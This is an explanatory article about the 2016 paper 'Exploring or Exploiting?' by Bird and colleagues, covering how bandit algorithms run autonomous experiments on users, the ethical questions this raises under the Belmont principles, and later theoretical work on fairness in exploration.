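# "Exploring or Exploiting?": Bird and Colleagues on the Ethics of Autonomous Experimentation in AI (2016)

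## What is autonomous experimentation, and where did the paper come from?

In autonomous experimentation, a learning system, not a person, chooses which treatment each user gets and adjusts its choices as results arrive. A news site does this when its software shows different stories to different readers, counts the clicks and changes what it shows next. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) is a short paper on the social and ethical implications of such systems. It sets out questions about how people design them, how they affect users, and why some common safeguards work poorly against them, but it reports no experiment.

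Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach wrote the paper and posted it in October 2016 on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, according to the publication list in Data & Society's *Sarah Bird*. They presented it on November 18 at New York University, at the workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Barocas had organized the first of these workshops with Moritz Hardt in December 2014, according to NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. Microsoft's web page for the paper leaves out Diaz, probably through a clerical slip, since the talk slides and the Data & Society entry both name all five.

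### From A/B tests to bandits

Online companies have run experiments on their users for decades, and the standard kind is the A/B test. An engineer prepares two versions of a page, software randomly assigns each visitor to one of them, and the engineer compares the results after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in clicks is very probably due to the page rather than the visitors. In a 2023 review, Nicholas Larsen and colleagues name Airbnb, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and Uber among the firms that have invested heavily in such tests.

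The method is wasteful, though. Half the visitors get the worse version for as long as the test runs, even if it's fairly clear by the second day which version is better. Each additional version also needs its own share of visitors.

An obvious remedy is to let software move visitors toward the better version during the test, but the software gets data only on the versions it shows. Suppose readers would click headline A 5% of the time and headline B 6% of the time, and nobody knows this yet. The site shows each headline to 100 readers, and by chance A gets six clicks and B gets three. A greedy algorithm, which always takes the action that looks best and never explores on purpose, now shows A to everybody. Its estimate for A falls toward 5%, but that is still higher than its 3% estimate for B, so it never shows B again. Over the next million visits, the site loses about 10,000 clicks. Computer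 scientists call this loss "regret", which is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The reward is whatever number the system tries to raise, such as clicks or minutes saved.

To get out of the trap, the software must sometimes show B even though B looks worse. This is exploration, which means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and the paper's title plays on the two terms. A bandit algorithm is a method for choosing repeatedly among actions when the chooser sees only the result of the action taken. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to work out which pays best while paying for every pull.

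A contextual bandit also uses information about the user or the situation. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each context to an action. *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a site that learns to show politics articles to adults and sports articles to teenagers.

The simplest method they describe is called epsilon-greedy. With a set probability, epsilon, the software picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it takes a default action, which may be the current best guess. Suppose a site has ten articles, an epsilon of 10% and one million visits, and its default is the article the system rates best. About 100,000 visits get a random article. A tenth of those get the default anyway, so about 90,000 visits get one of the nine alternatives, roughly 10,000 for each. If 5% of readers click the default and an average of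 4% click the others, the site loses about 900 clicks by exploring. In exchange, it gets a decent measurement of every alternative, so a mistake like the one about headline B does not last.

People chose the ten articles, the 10% and what to count. The software did everything else, including selecting those 90,000 visits, and it will continue until somebody turns it off.

### The Decision Service

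Bird knew this technology from the inside, as one of the twelve authors of the paper on Microsoft's Decision Service, a general-purpose system for running contextual bandits. The service works in a loop of four steps:

1. Explore: when a visitor arrives, the system picks an action, partly at random.
2. Log: it records the context, the action, the reward that followed and the probability with which it had picked that action.
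3. Learn: it trains an improved policy on the log.
4. Deploy: it puts the new policy into use, and the loop starts over.

On the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal, the service allowed ten minutes for a click and deployed a new model every five minutes.

The service has to randomize for the reason the headline example gives: a pile of data about the favored action, however large, cannot reveal how the others would have done. Agarwal and colleagues also get something further out of the randomness. Because the log holds the probability of each choice, they can estimate how well a policy would have performed even if no visitor ever met it. The simplest formula for this is

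estimated reward of a policy = (1/N) × sum of (reward ÷ probability),

where N is the number of visits in the log and the sum covers only those visits on which the policy would have picked the same action that the system did pick. In the ten-article example, each alternative has a 1% chance of appearing on any visit. A click on one of them therefore counts as 100 clicks, because it stands in for all the similar visits on which the system showed something else. The default has a 91% chance of appearing, and a click on it counts as about 1.1. If some article had no chance of appearing at all, the log would hold no evidence about any policy's decision to show it.

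This is where the system's large claim over A/B testing comes from. In an A/B test, a visit is evidence only about the version that the visitor got. In the Decision Service's log, one visit is evidence about every policy that would have made the same choice. The data that A/B tests need grow in proportion to the number of policies, while the data the Decision Service needs grow with the logarithm of that number. Agarwal and colleagues say that in one realistic scenario the method can handle a billion policies for the data cost of 21 A/B tests. (The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, which makes the figure less mysterious than it sounds.)

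The saving depends on how much the system explores. The margin of error on the estimates shrinks with the square root of the product of the number of visits and the smallest probability that any action gets. An operator who cuts that probability to a quarter of its value needs four times as many visits for the same precision, so anyone who wants quick answers has a reason to explore more. Agarwal and colleagues also count it as an advantage that nobody has to approve the policies under test, or even know what they are, while the data come in. This saves engineers a great deal of work, but it also removes a chance for someone to review the experiment beforehand.

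MSN used an ordinary A/B test to compare the service with its editors' ordering of the stories. Over two weeks, the click-through rate rose by more than 25% in one segment of the homepage, the Slate, and by 5.3% in another, the Panel, which gets ten times the traffic. Sessions per user and average session length held steady or improved, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that clicks were a fair proxy for MSN's longer-term goals. Complex, a publisher with only about 35,000 events a day, gained more than 30% over its editors' choices. TrackRevenue, which selects landing pages for in-app ads, gained 18%. Its baseline was already a bandit algorithm that ignored context, so the 18% measures the value of context alone and is not directly comparable with the gains over human editors.

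The builders reported these numbers themselves, as averages that combine visitors who got the learned policy's choice with those who got a random one. The second group was large on MSN, whose page serves tens of millions of users. The site set epsilon at 33%, so on about a third of decisions the system picked the story for the most prominent slot at random, unless the editors had locked it. The risk to any one reader was small, since editors had already selected every story in the pool. But Agarwal and colleagues meant the service for much more than news. One of their examples is a health device that sets its owner's activity target for the coming week, where a poor random choice might matter more.

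Unlike an A/B test, MSN's experiment was also designed to continue indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of MSN data, froze it and tested it on the next two days. It achieved 73% of the click-through rate of a freshly trained policy on the first of those days and 46% on the second. News goes stale, so a system that stops experimenting soon performs worse.

According to the timeline in Microsoft Research's *Multiworld Testing*, Microsoft first tried the service on MSN in September 2015 and deployed it on all of MSN's personalized news traffic in January 2016, the year the paper appeared. Microsoft opened the service to outsiders that July. In *The Multiworld Testing Decision Service*, Langford (2016) announced that automatic setup took a few minutes and that the baseline cost was about 20 cents an hour. Until then, successful contextual bandits had typically needed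 engineers and expert data scientists working together. Now, Langford said, a newcomer needed the right permissions and a reasonable idea of what a good feature (a piece of information the system can learn from) is.

Microsoft Research dates the public preview of a hosted version of the system, Custom Decision Service, to May 2017. By 2019 this had become Azure Personalizer, a product that let businesses tailor content to each user, according to Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Microsoft stopped letting customers create new Personalizer resources on September 20, 2023, and its *Personalizer documentation* and *Ending Support in 2026* both give October 1, 2026 as the retirement date for the whole service. Langford's team had released the original system as open source, so the method remains available without the product.

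### Facebook and the months before the paper

Meanwhile, public debate about experiments on users had focused on a different kind of study. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people to see whether emotions spread through a social network (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). The software omitted some friends' posts containing positive words for one group of users, and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. For control groups, the software omitted a similar proportion of posts regardless of emotional content. Omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

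The effects were tiny, but statistically significant because the samples were so large. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Cutting negative posts produced shifts of similar size in the opposite direction.

*Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research in the digital age, describes in its section *Emotional Contagion* an enormous outcry within days of the Facebook study's publication. Critics objected that participants had consented only to Facebook's standard terms of service, and that no third party had reviewed the ethics of the study. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Inder Verma,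 the journal's editor-in-chief, responded in July 2014 with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He defended the decision to publish and noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but he called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

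The Facebook study that caused so much anger was a conventional experiment. Three identifiable people designed it around a hypothesis, fixed the conditions in advance and ended it after a week. A review board could have read their plan, though none took the case. The Decision Service has no such plan to review, because the policies it will apply to visitors next week do not exist yet.

On February 22, 2016, Barocas and Diaz held the day-long *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* in San Francisco at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. In their statement for the workshop, they complained that discussion since the Facebook affair had been too narrow, dealing mostly with studies explicitly about human behavior. They argued that tests meant only to improve a technical system are also experiments on humans, because they systematically vary what users experience. Their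 examples included slow-down experiments, in which a company studies how users respond to page loading times, and automated experiments with explore-exploit algorithms.

The agenda had a separate heading for automated experimentation, with bandit algorithms as the example. It included questions about how to audit such systems to detect unethical experimentation and how to optimize them to avoid it. It also included the question of when researchers or companies might be ethically obliged to experiment, which the Facebook controversy had given people little encouragement to ask.

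Four days before that meeting, Microsoft Research had set up a project on the same subject, with Crawford, Bird and Wallach as its members. The description in Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) opens with nearly the same sentence as the later paper's abstract, stating that large-scale experimentation on users is nothing new in computer science. It adds that there had been very little public or scientific debate about how autonomous experiments work and whom they affect. So by late February all five future authors were working on the question, two through the workshop and three through the project.

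In the abstract they published that autumn, Bird and colleagues name transportation and healthcare as examples of the critical infrastructure at stake, and say that companies were already trying out autonomous experimentation "on a massive scale". MSN had been running such experiments on its readers for about nine months when the paper was posted on SSRN.

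## What does the paper argue?

Bird and colleagues argue that experiments run by learning systems bring their own risks, which the uproar over Facebook's study did little to reveal, and that these systems raise some moral questions. The abstract only outlines their questions about design, users and safeguards, and their talk slides add an ethical framework from medical research. Later papers that cite the work give some of its details, including a case about driving directions.

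The plan had changed slightly since February, when the questions on Microsoft's project page were how people design these experiments, how the experiments affect "individuals and communities", and what the long-term ramifications may be. By the autumn, the failure of safeguards had replaced the last of these. That was probably an improvement, since a company can find out now whether a consent form works.

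### Design, effects and safeguards

People make some of the most important moral choices before the software makes any decisions. They choose the reward, the list of permitted actions and the amount of exploration. A navigation service whose reward is total minutes saved will delay one driver by twenty minutes if a thousand others save two seconds each, because they save 33 minutes in total. If its engineers count every minute of delay beyond the tenth as five minutes, the twenty-minute delay counts as 60, and the same software will reject the trade. Both versions are competent engineering. Engineers can't use bandit theory to decide which one to build, and the authors' distinction between computational and normative questions fits this case well.

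The reward itself may be the problem. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) object that fairness research tends to treat a harmful objective as a design flaw, when a company may have chosen it deliberately. They point out that Uber could match riders to drivers so that every group of drivers earns similar wages, while the matching keeps all of those wages low.

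Later papers cite Bird and colleagues for two different complaints about how experimentation affects users. Overdorf and colleagues cite them for the point that the operator benefits while users and their surroundings carry the risk. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) cites them for the worry that some people or groups may get too much of the downside of exploration and too little of the upside compared with other users. The two complaints call for different remedies. A company that spread the risk evenly would largely address the worry about groups, but it would still be profiting from delays it imposed on other people.

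*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) cites the paper on the more basic question of whether anyone can justify taking the risk at all. It treats exploration as comparable to releasing an untested system into the world, and it illustrates the danger with the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Those deaths show how dangerous failures on public roads can be, but they are weaker evidence about exploration in the bandit sense, because a company can collect driving data without letting a learning system try actions to see what happens.

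Bird and colleagues name no particular safeguard in their abstract. The usual ones are consent and advance review, and both work best when somebody knows beforehand what will happen to whom. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), which describes a system that learns how to respond to abuse on a social network, shows why consent can be difficult to obtain. Nobody could predict which accounts the classifiers would flag, so the researchers would have had to ask every user of the network, or each flagged user at the moment the system acted. They did neither, partly because people who know they are in a security study may change their behavior. A study run by hand would have that problem just as much.

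Advance review works somewhat better, because people know the possible actions before the system starts. On a news site, a reviewer could read every story the system might show. This works as long as any harm comes from the action itself. A fitness device is harder to review because the harm depends on who receives the action. A weekly target of 70,000 steps may be fine for most owners but dangerous for one recovering from heart surgery, and the system is still trying to learn which targets suit which people.

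The fitness device also helps to explain why the authors stress transportation and healthcare, infrastructure on which, they note, large populations depend. In February, Microsoft's project page had attributed the urgency to "infrastructural changes in the computing environment", so the authors had shifted their focus from computing by the autumn. The abstract doesn't explain why dependence matters, but it means that a bad choice can do more damage and that users can't easily leave, whereas a reader who dislikes MSN's front page can go to another site in a second.

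According to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022), exploration in medicine also conflicts with a clinician's obligation to treat each patient as well as possible, and its harms may fall more heavily on some subgroups. Still, the deployments that Microsoft's engineers reported in 2016 were in news and advertising. For healthcare at least, Bird and colleagues' paper reads more as a warning about future uses of the method than as a criticism of existing ones.

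### The Belmont principles

Bird and colleagues take their standard from the Belmont Report, in which a US national commission set out the principles behind research on human subjects. The commission developed the report through four days of discussion in February 1976 and nearly four years of monthly meetings, according to *Read the Belmont Report*, the health department's (HHS) online edition. The government published it in April 1979. Bird and colleagues restate each of its three principles for users in a few words on their slides.

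Under the principle of respect for persons, researchers should treat people as capable of making their own decisions and protect those whose capacity to do so is limited, such as young children. In most research, this means that subjects join voluntarily and with adequate information. On the slides, the principle is presented as protecting users' autonomy.

The commission understood beneficence as an obligation with two rules: do no harm, and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms". The wording in the slides is "minimize risk for users".

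Justice concerns who ought to receive the benefits of research and who ought to bear its burdens. It is unjust to burden someone unduly or to deny someone a benefit without good reason. Bird and colleagues understand justice as the fair distribution of risk.

The slides keep risk and leave out benefit, though it would be unfair to make much of this when a slide has room for so few words. A system that never explored would distribute exploration risk equally, because it would impose none, but it would also keep giving people the worse headline or the worse treatment forever. The commission described nearly the same problem 37 years before the FAT/ML talk: "Learning what will in fact benefit may require exposing persons to risk."

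The commission also recalled a stricter rule from the physiologist Claude Bernard, that one should not injure one person regardless of the benefits to others. Exploration conflicts with this rule. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a 2018 survey, describes exploration, in settings where each decision concerns a person, as sacrificing that person's well-being for the potential benefit of people who come later. The commission offered no formula and left researchers and reviewers to decide when the benefits justify the risk and when to forgo the benefits.

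A prior question is whether the Belmont principles apply at all, since the commission separated research from practice. It defined practice as interventions designed solely to help a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, usually under a written protocol. Exploitation closely resembles practice and exploration closely resembles research, but a bandit algorithm may switch from one to the other between two visitors. Under the commission's rule for mixed cases, any element of research in an activity makes the whole activity subject to review.

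A company could reply that the click rate of a headline that will soon be stale is not generalizable knowledge, and on a strict reading of the definition it may be right. The reply is less convincing for a medical system that learns which patients respond to which dose. Bird and colleagues apply the principles to users generally, in agreement with the statement for the *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation*, which counted even routine product tests as experiments on humans.

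### Who tests the road?

The paper applies the principles to driving directions. Raghavan and colleagues credit Bird and colleagues with raising fairness concerns about directions for different populations of drivers, and built a mathematical model with that problem in mind.

A service that learns travel times from its users must send somebody down an uncertain road to find out how fast it is. Suppose the highway takes 30 minutes and, based on the service's data, a back road has a 30% chance of taking 20 minutes and a 70% chance of taking 45. The expected time on the back road is 37.5 minutes, so a driver who only wants to get home quickly today should stay on the highway. But suppose ten test trips would show which it is. If the back road is fast, each of the next thousand drivers saves ten minutes. On average, the test trips add a total of 75 minutes of driving and save later drivers 3,000,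 ignoring the congestion that a thousand extra cars would cause.

The total benefit is excellent, but it doesn't show who bears the losses. A commuter who draws a test trip loses an average of 7.5 minutes that day, then gains an average of three minutes on every later trip, and so comes out ahead after three more trips. A visitor on the way to the airport loses the same 7.5 minutes and never uses the road again. If the service picks its ten drivers at random, both run the same risk on that trip, but only the commuter benefits later. Distributing risk evenly is therefore not enough to make the arrangement just in the commission's sense, which also covers benefits.

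The size of a district also matters. If every uncertain road needs ten test trips, a district with a thousand trips a day gives up 1% of one day's trips for each road, while a district with fifty gives up 20%. A driver in the small district is twenty times as likely to be a tester, and fewer neighbors benefit from the result. This disparity can arise without anyone at the company intending or even noticing it.

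Alex Rosenblat and Tim Hwang, two researchers at Data & Society, consider what the drivers knew. Using Google Maps, Waze and the experiences of Uber drivers as examples, they ask how machine learning can violate users' expectations without disclosure, when the platform itself often created those expectations. If an app offers a driver "the fastest route" and sends the car down the back road, the label contradicts the app's own estimates. The driver has a grievance even if the road turns out to be fast and the trip takes only 20 minutes. Because no harm occurred, that grievance is hard to explain in terms of risk and its distribution. It fits easily under respect for persons, since the commission counted withholding information someone needs for a considered judgment as a lack of respect.

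It would help if the app marked the back road as uncertain and invited drivers to try it. Those with time to spare would be the most likely to accept, which is a decent way to share out delays. But the data would be worse, because volunteers may not drive like everybody else. Some drivers may also not feel free to decline, such as an Uber driver whose income depends on the app.

These calculations leave out the people who live on the back road. Overdorf and colleagues observe that Waze has no direct way to hear from non-users affected by the traffic it sends. They cite a *Los Angeles Times* column about spinouts and crashes on one of the city's steepest streets, and they mention residents elsewhere who fought back by falsely reporting road closures and heavy traffic. Their point also applies to exploitation. An app that keeps sending cars down a residential street has presumably already learned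 that the street is fast and is exploiting that knowledge, so ending its experiments would give those residents no relief.

### What does automation add?

Much of this would also be true if an engineer tested the back road by hand. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) lists ethical problems that digital field experiments raise even without a learning algorithm. Software makes it very cheap to add participants, so it is uncertain how many people an experiment could hurt. Researchers may be unable to tell whether its risks and benefits are shared fairly across the population. On many platforms, they don't know whether a user is old enough to consent.

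Automation may even reduce total harm. EGAP, a research network in political science, points out in *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* that an experiment with fixed proportions can be viewed as the extreme case in which every subject is used only for exploration. An A/B test of the back road on a thousand drivers sends 500 of them down it. If the road takes 45 minutes, they lose 7,500 minutes in total, compared with 150 for a system that stops after its ten test trips. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) accordingly offers the prospect of "even more ethical experiments", but insists that the ordinary rules on informed consent and the risks of each treatment still apply.

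Not experimenting has drawbacks too. In a 2015 op-ed discussed in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), Christopher Chabris and a co-author argued that testing people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing version A on everyone. The co-author calls the failure to see this "the A/B illusion". If a company keeps all its drivers on the highway out of habit and the back road is faster, each driver loses ten minutes a day. That is a good reason to test the back road, but it doesn't settle whose time the company should use for the test.

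Automation makes the most difference to that choice. In a simple A/B test, a coin flip gives every driver the same chance of getting the worse road, a crude sort of fairness that nobody has to monitor. The simplest bandits, which explore uniformly at random, keep that property on their random trips, but a system that uses information about drivers to decide where it needs more data does not. An engineer can describe the A/B test completely in one sentence before it starts. With a learning system, the engineer can describe the update rule but may still not know that most of last month's test trips fell on one small district.

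Someone would have to check. If the service logs the probability of every choice, as Microsoft's did, the log may be better evidence than a hand-run test provides. But an audit of the log comes after the drivers have lost their time. So the claim of "unique risks" is strongest on how the burden is distributed and when review happens. It is much weaker on consent, which is usually missing from ordinary A/B tests too, and on the overall amount of harm.

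### Among the early fairness papers

Most fairness research at the time was about decisions made with machine learning and the models behind them, rather than about experimentation. NIPS described the subject of the first FAT/ML workshop, in 2014, as the role of machine learning in "consequential decision-making" in areas such as employment, education and policing, with discrimination a central concern. Most of the other 2016 talks in the archive that holds Bird and colleagues' slides fit this description or concern the models behind such decisions. "'Why Should I Trust You?'" offers a way to explain a classifier's individual predictions. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" deals with gender stereotypes in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent words, and with how to remove those stereotypes. In both cases, somebody has already collected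 the data and trained the model.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, makes the sharpest comparison. It concerns the errors of a trained classifier. A lender's model satisfies the condition in the title if, among applicants who would in fact repay, it approves the same share of every group:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B).

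If the model approves 80% of the good borrowers in one group and 60% in the other, the lender has to adjust its decision rule until the two rates match. AFOG (2018), a Berkeley research group on algorithmic fairness, listed this among the methods for allocating opportunities fairly.

To check the condition, however, the lender needs to know which applicants would repay, and it normally learns this only about the people it lends to. To get data on the others, somebody has to lend to applicants the model would reject. This is exploration, and Hardt, Price and Srebro's definition doesn't account for the losses it can cause. The lending case also complicates Bird and colleagues' view of exploration as a risk that users bear, because the people selected for the test get loans, which help some of them and leave others with debts they can't repay.

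The field was slow to move in this direction. Two years later, Overdorf and colleagues still complained that fairness research often treated both the algorithm and its environment as fixed, though they noted exceptions. That same year, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* found that most research dealt with batch classification, in which a model learns from a finished data set, and called for more work on the ethics of exploration.

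One talk on the 2016 list, "Fairness in Learning", did deal with bandits. Raghavan and colleagues place it in a line of research on limited resources such as bank loans, where the rule is that nobody should lose out to a less qualified applicant. That rule protects the people an algorithm chooses among. A driver on the back road is not competing with anyone for a place, so the service could wrong that driver without breaking the rule.

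## Does exploration burden some users unfairly?

Within two years of Bird and colleagues' talk, theorists had proved theorems about the fairness concern it raised. Raghavan and colleagues showed that a learning system can serve a minority worse because a majority uses it too, even though more users mean more data. They also proved that no algorithm can always prevent this.

Their measure starts from regret. If T users arrive one after another,

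regret = sum over all T users of (expected reward of the best action for that user − expected reward of the action the system chose).

Minority regret is the same sum taken over minority users only. To isolate the majority's effect, they imagine running the same algorithm twice, once on everybody and once on the minority alone:

group externality = minority regret on the minority alone − minority regret on everybody.

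If the minority loses two units when it is alone and five when the majority is also present, the externality is −3, and the majority has made the minority worse off. In the model, a single policy is best for everyone, so any harm comes from the learning process and not from a conflict between the groups' interests.

### Two bridges

Their example is a navigation service whose drivers all want to reach the same place, over one of two bridges. Out of a million drivers, on average:

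- 950,000 belong to the majority and can reach only the top bridge.
- 47,500 belong to the minority and can reach only the bottom bridge.
- 2,500 belong to the minority and can take either.

Only the 2,500 drivers with a choice can incur regret. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. 50% of drivers who take one bridge arrive on time, compared with 49.9% of those who take the other, and the service has no information about which bridge is better. The gap is 1/√T, where T is the number of drivers, or one in a thousand for a million drivers.

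The service uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that gives little-tried actions the benefit of the doubt. In this example it sends each driver over the available bridge with the higher score, where

score = average reward so far + f ÷ √(number of trips so far).

The theorem requires an f of at least 2√(log T), which is about 7.4 here. By the end of the run, the bonus for uncertainty is about 0.008 for the top bridge, after 950,000 trips, and 0.033 for the bottom one, after about 50,000. That gap is roughly 25 times the real difference between the bridges, so it determines the choice in nearly every case, and the 2,500 go over the bottom bridge whichever bridge is better.

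Without the majority, the top bridge would be the one with little data, so LinUCB would send the 2,500 drivers over it. The majority's data lead LinUCB to send them over the bottom bridge instead, which hurts them if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom bridge is better.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that in the favorable case minority regret stays below a constant, however large T is. In the unfavorable case it grows at least in proportion to √T, so having a hundred times as many drivers raises the minimum loss tenfold.

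A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to tell the bridges apart reliably. After 50,000 trips, the standard error of the bottom bridge's on-time rate is about 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the gap the service is trying to detect. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least as fast as √T. So no algorithm can always come close to the better of LinUCB's two runs, with and without the majority.

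These are statements about growth rates, and the loss in the example is tiny. At worst, 2,500 drivers each lose one chance in a thousand of arriving on time, which adds 2.5 late arrivals in a million trips. The impossibility proof guarantees only about 0.002 of a late arrival, because its constants are very loose. Before anyone knows which bridge is better, the 2,500 are also as likely to gain from the majority's presence as to lose by it, so the example proves that the harm is possible but not that minorities tend to suffer it.

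Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, go further and call the example "somewhat pathological", because the gap between the bridges depends on how many drivers there will be. They show that if the gap stays fixed as the number of drivers grows, the harm becomes negligible in the long run and the majority can only help.

### When users vary enough

Raghavan and colleagues also describe conditions under which the greedy algorithm nearly eliminates the harm. This is surprising because the same algorithm got stuck on the worse headline, since clicks on one headline are no evidence about another.

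They assume that rewards are linear, meaning that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, with fixed but unknown weights. A route's features might be its length and its numbers of traffic lights and left turns. Each trip is then evidence about the weights, and so about other routes. If one route's features are exactly the average of two others', the average reward on those two is an estimate of the first route's expected reward.

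They also assume that contexts vary at random, with a small normally distributed disturbance shifting every feature of every action for each user. The greedy algorithm always picks the route that looks best, but because users differ in this way, it still collects data on many combinations of features and improves its estimates of all the weights without deliberately exploring.

Under these assumptions, running the greedy algorithm on everybody gives a minority regret of at most Y times that of any rival algorithm, plus a small extra term. The rival's minority regret is measured with and without the majority, and the bound uses the lower figure. Y is the number of users between updates, and the proof needs it to be at least 1/ρ² times some logarithmic factors, where ρ is the size of the random disturbance. If ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is already 100 before the logarithmic factors. The harm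 therefore vanishes in terms of growth rates, but a real company might still notice the multiplier.

Even so, this is the most encouraging answer to Bird and colleagues in the theoretical literature, because where it applies, nobody has to explore for the sake of later users. It doesn't apply to the two bridges, since every driver who can reach a bridge has the same features for it, and a trip over one bridge gives no information about the other.

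In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth call such results preliminary because they hold only for a linear policy and for data that follow a linear model. Even so, Chouldechova and Roth list the need to explore as one of three common causes of unfairness in machine learning, along with human bias in the data and the tendency of models that minimize average error to fit the majority. They cite Bird and colleagues for the point that exploring on people can be unethical. They also ask how much learning would slow if doctors refused to give any patient a treatment that looks inferior, and whether the delay would itself create unfairness.

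### Who explores for whom?

Some people avoid exploring by watching others do it. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares an agent who learns alone with one who can observe another learner. The solitary agent's regret must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The observer can keep regret below a constant if the other learner either tries every option often enough or does well enough overall. If the other learner does well enough, the observer doesn't even need to know how the other's choices turned out, because a competent learner ends up choosing the best option most of the time.

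Their examples of free riding include diners who read restaurant ratings and advertisers who pay for services that track competitors' ads. When tastes differ, an observer keeps this advantage only if they know the other agents' characteristics and results, and resemble some combination of those agents. Someone with very unusual tastes has to do more of their own exploring.

Free riders don't obviously wrong anyone. A diner who tries a new restaurant out of curiosity and reviews it loses nothing when strangers read the review. The complaint of unfairness is stronger when a central system decides who explores, which is the case Baek and Farias study.

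Suppose two groups share an option that is bad for both, with an average reward of 0. Group A also has an option worth 0.5, and group B has one worth 0.7. The system can only estimate the shared option's average reward, so it has to test that option now and then. Each test lowers the expected reward by 0.5 in group A and by 0.7 in group B. A system that minimizes total regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best option) therefore gives almost all the tests to group A, whose prospects were already worse. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds with a standard algorithm, group B's regret barely rose after about 200 rounds, while group A's kept rising.

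Baek and Farias prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Any algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves the group whose best option has the lowest reward no better off than if it had learned alone. This result is more worrying than the case of the two bridges, because the gap is fixed and the direction of the unfairness is predictable. The complaint is milder, though, because group A is no worse off than it would be alone and only misses the benefits of learning together. That matters if justice covers benefits as well as burdens, as the Belmont commission held.

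Their alternative comes from the economics of bargaining. They define each group's gain as its regret when learning alone minus its regret in the shared system, and then choose the policy that maximizes

sum over groups of log(gain).

The logarithm falls without limit as a group's gain approaches zero, so the system can't leave any group with nothing unless that is unavoidable. In the simulation, this raised total regret by 4.7%.

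They also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. They fitted a linear model to the records of 5,700 patients, with three dose levels and three racial groups, and calculated long-run rates of regret:

| Patients | Each group learns alone | Lowest total regret | Fair sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Group B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
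| Group C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, groups A and B avoid about 93% of the regret they would have had alone, and group C avoids 10%. Fair sharing raises group C's figure to 31% and increases total regret by only 1%. Most of the regret taken off group C falls on group B, whose regret more than quadruples, and group B's patients might not consider that fair. These figures were calculated from a model, not measured in patients dosed by an algorithm.

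Baek and Farias cite both Raghavan and colleagues and Jung and colleagues, but not Bird and colleagues, whose influence on this line of work had become indirect by then. In *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, Blanchard and Goyal (2025) try to minimize the regret of whichever group does worst. Their algorithm sets the same limit on each group's expected loss from exploring in a round, so a group that expects to lose more from an uncertain option tests it less. When a hundred groups share all their options, the bound on the worst-off group's regret falls to about a tenth of what it would be alone, but cooperation doesn't help if the groups have no options in common.

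### Fairness between candidates

Loan applicants, unlike drivers, compete with one another. *Fairness in Learning* (2016), by Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns, Jamie Morgenstern and Aaron Roth, defines an applicant's quality as the expected reward from choosing that applicant. It calls an algorithm unfair if it ever favors a less qualified applicant over a more qualified one.

This seems to suit the lender, who also wants the best applicants, but a lender who is still learning doesn't know who they are. Suppose the estimated chance of repayment is 60% for one applicant, give or take five points, and 55% for another, give or take fifteen. A greedy algorithm picks the first. An optimistic one like LinUCB picks the second, whose chance could be as high as 70%, compared with at most 65% for the first. Either algorithm could be favoring the less qualified person. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and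 Contextual Bandits* (2016), a follow-up, describes an algorithm that avoids this by giving nobody preference until it is certain who is better. Until then it has to hold something like a lottery, which is why Joseph and his co-authors find that fairness always slows learning.

The definition thus permits random exploration but forbids targeted exploration. It doesn't cover what happens to applicants after they are selected, so giving someone a ruinous loan through a fair lottery doesn't count as unfair. The original analysis also assumed that exactly one member of each group applies in each round and that the lender picks exactly one of them. The follow-up dropped both assumptions, partly because they forced people to compete when a real lender could approve every qualified applicant.

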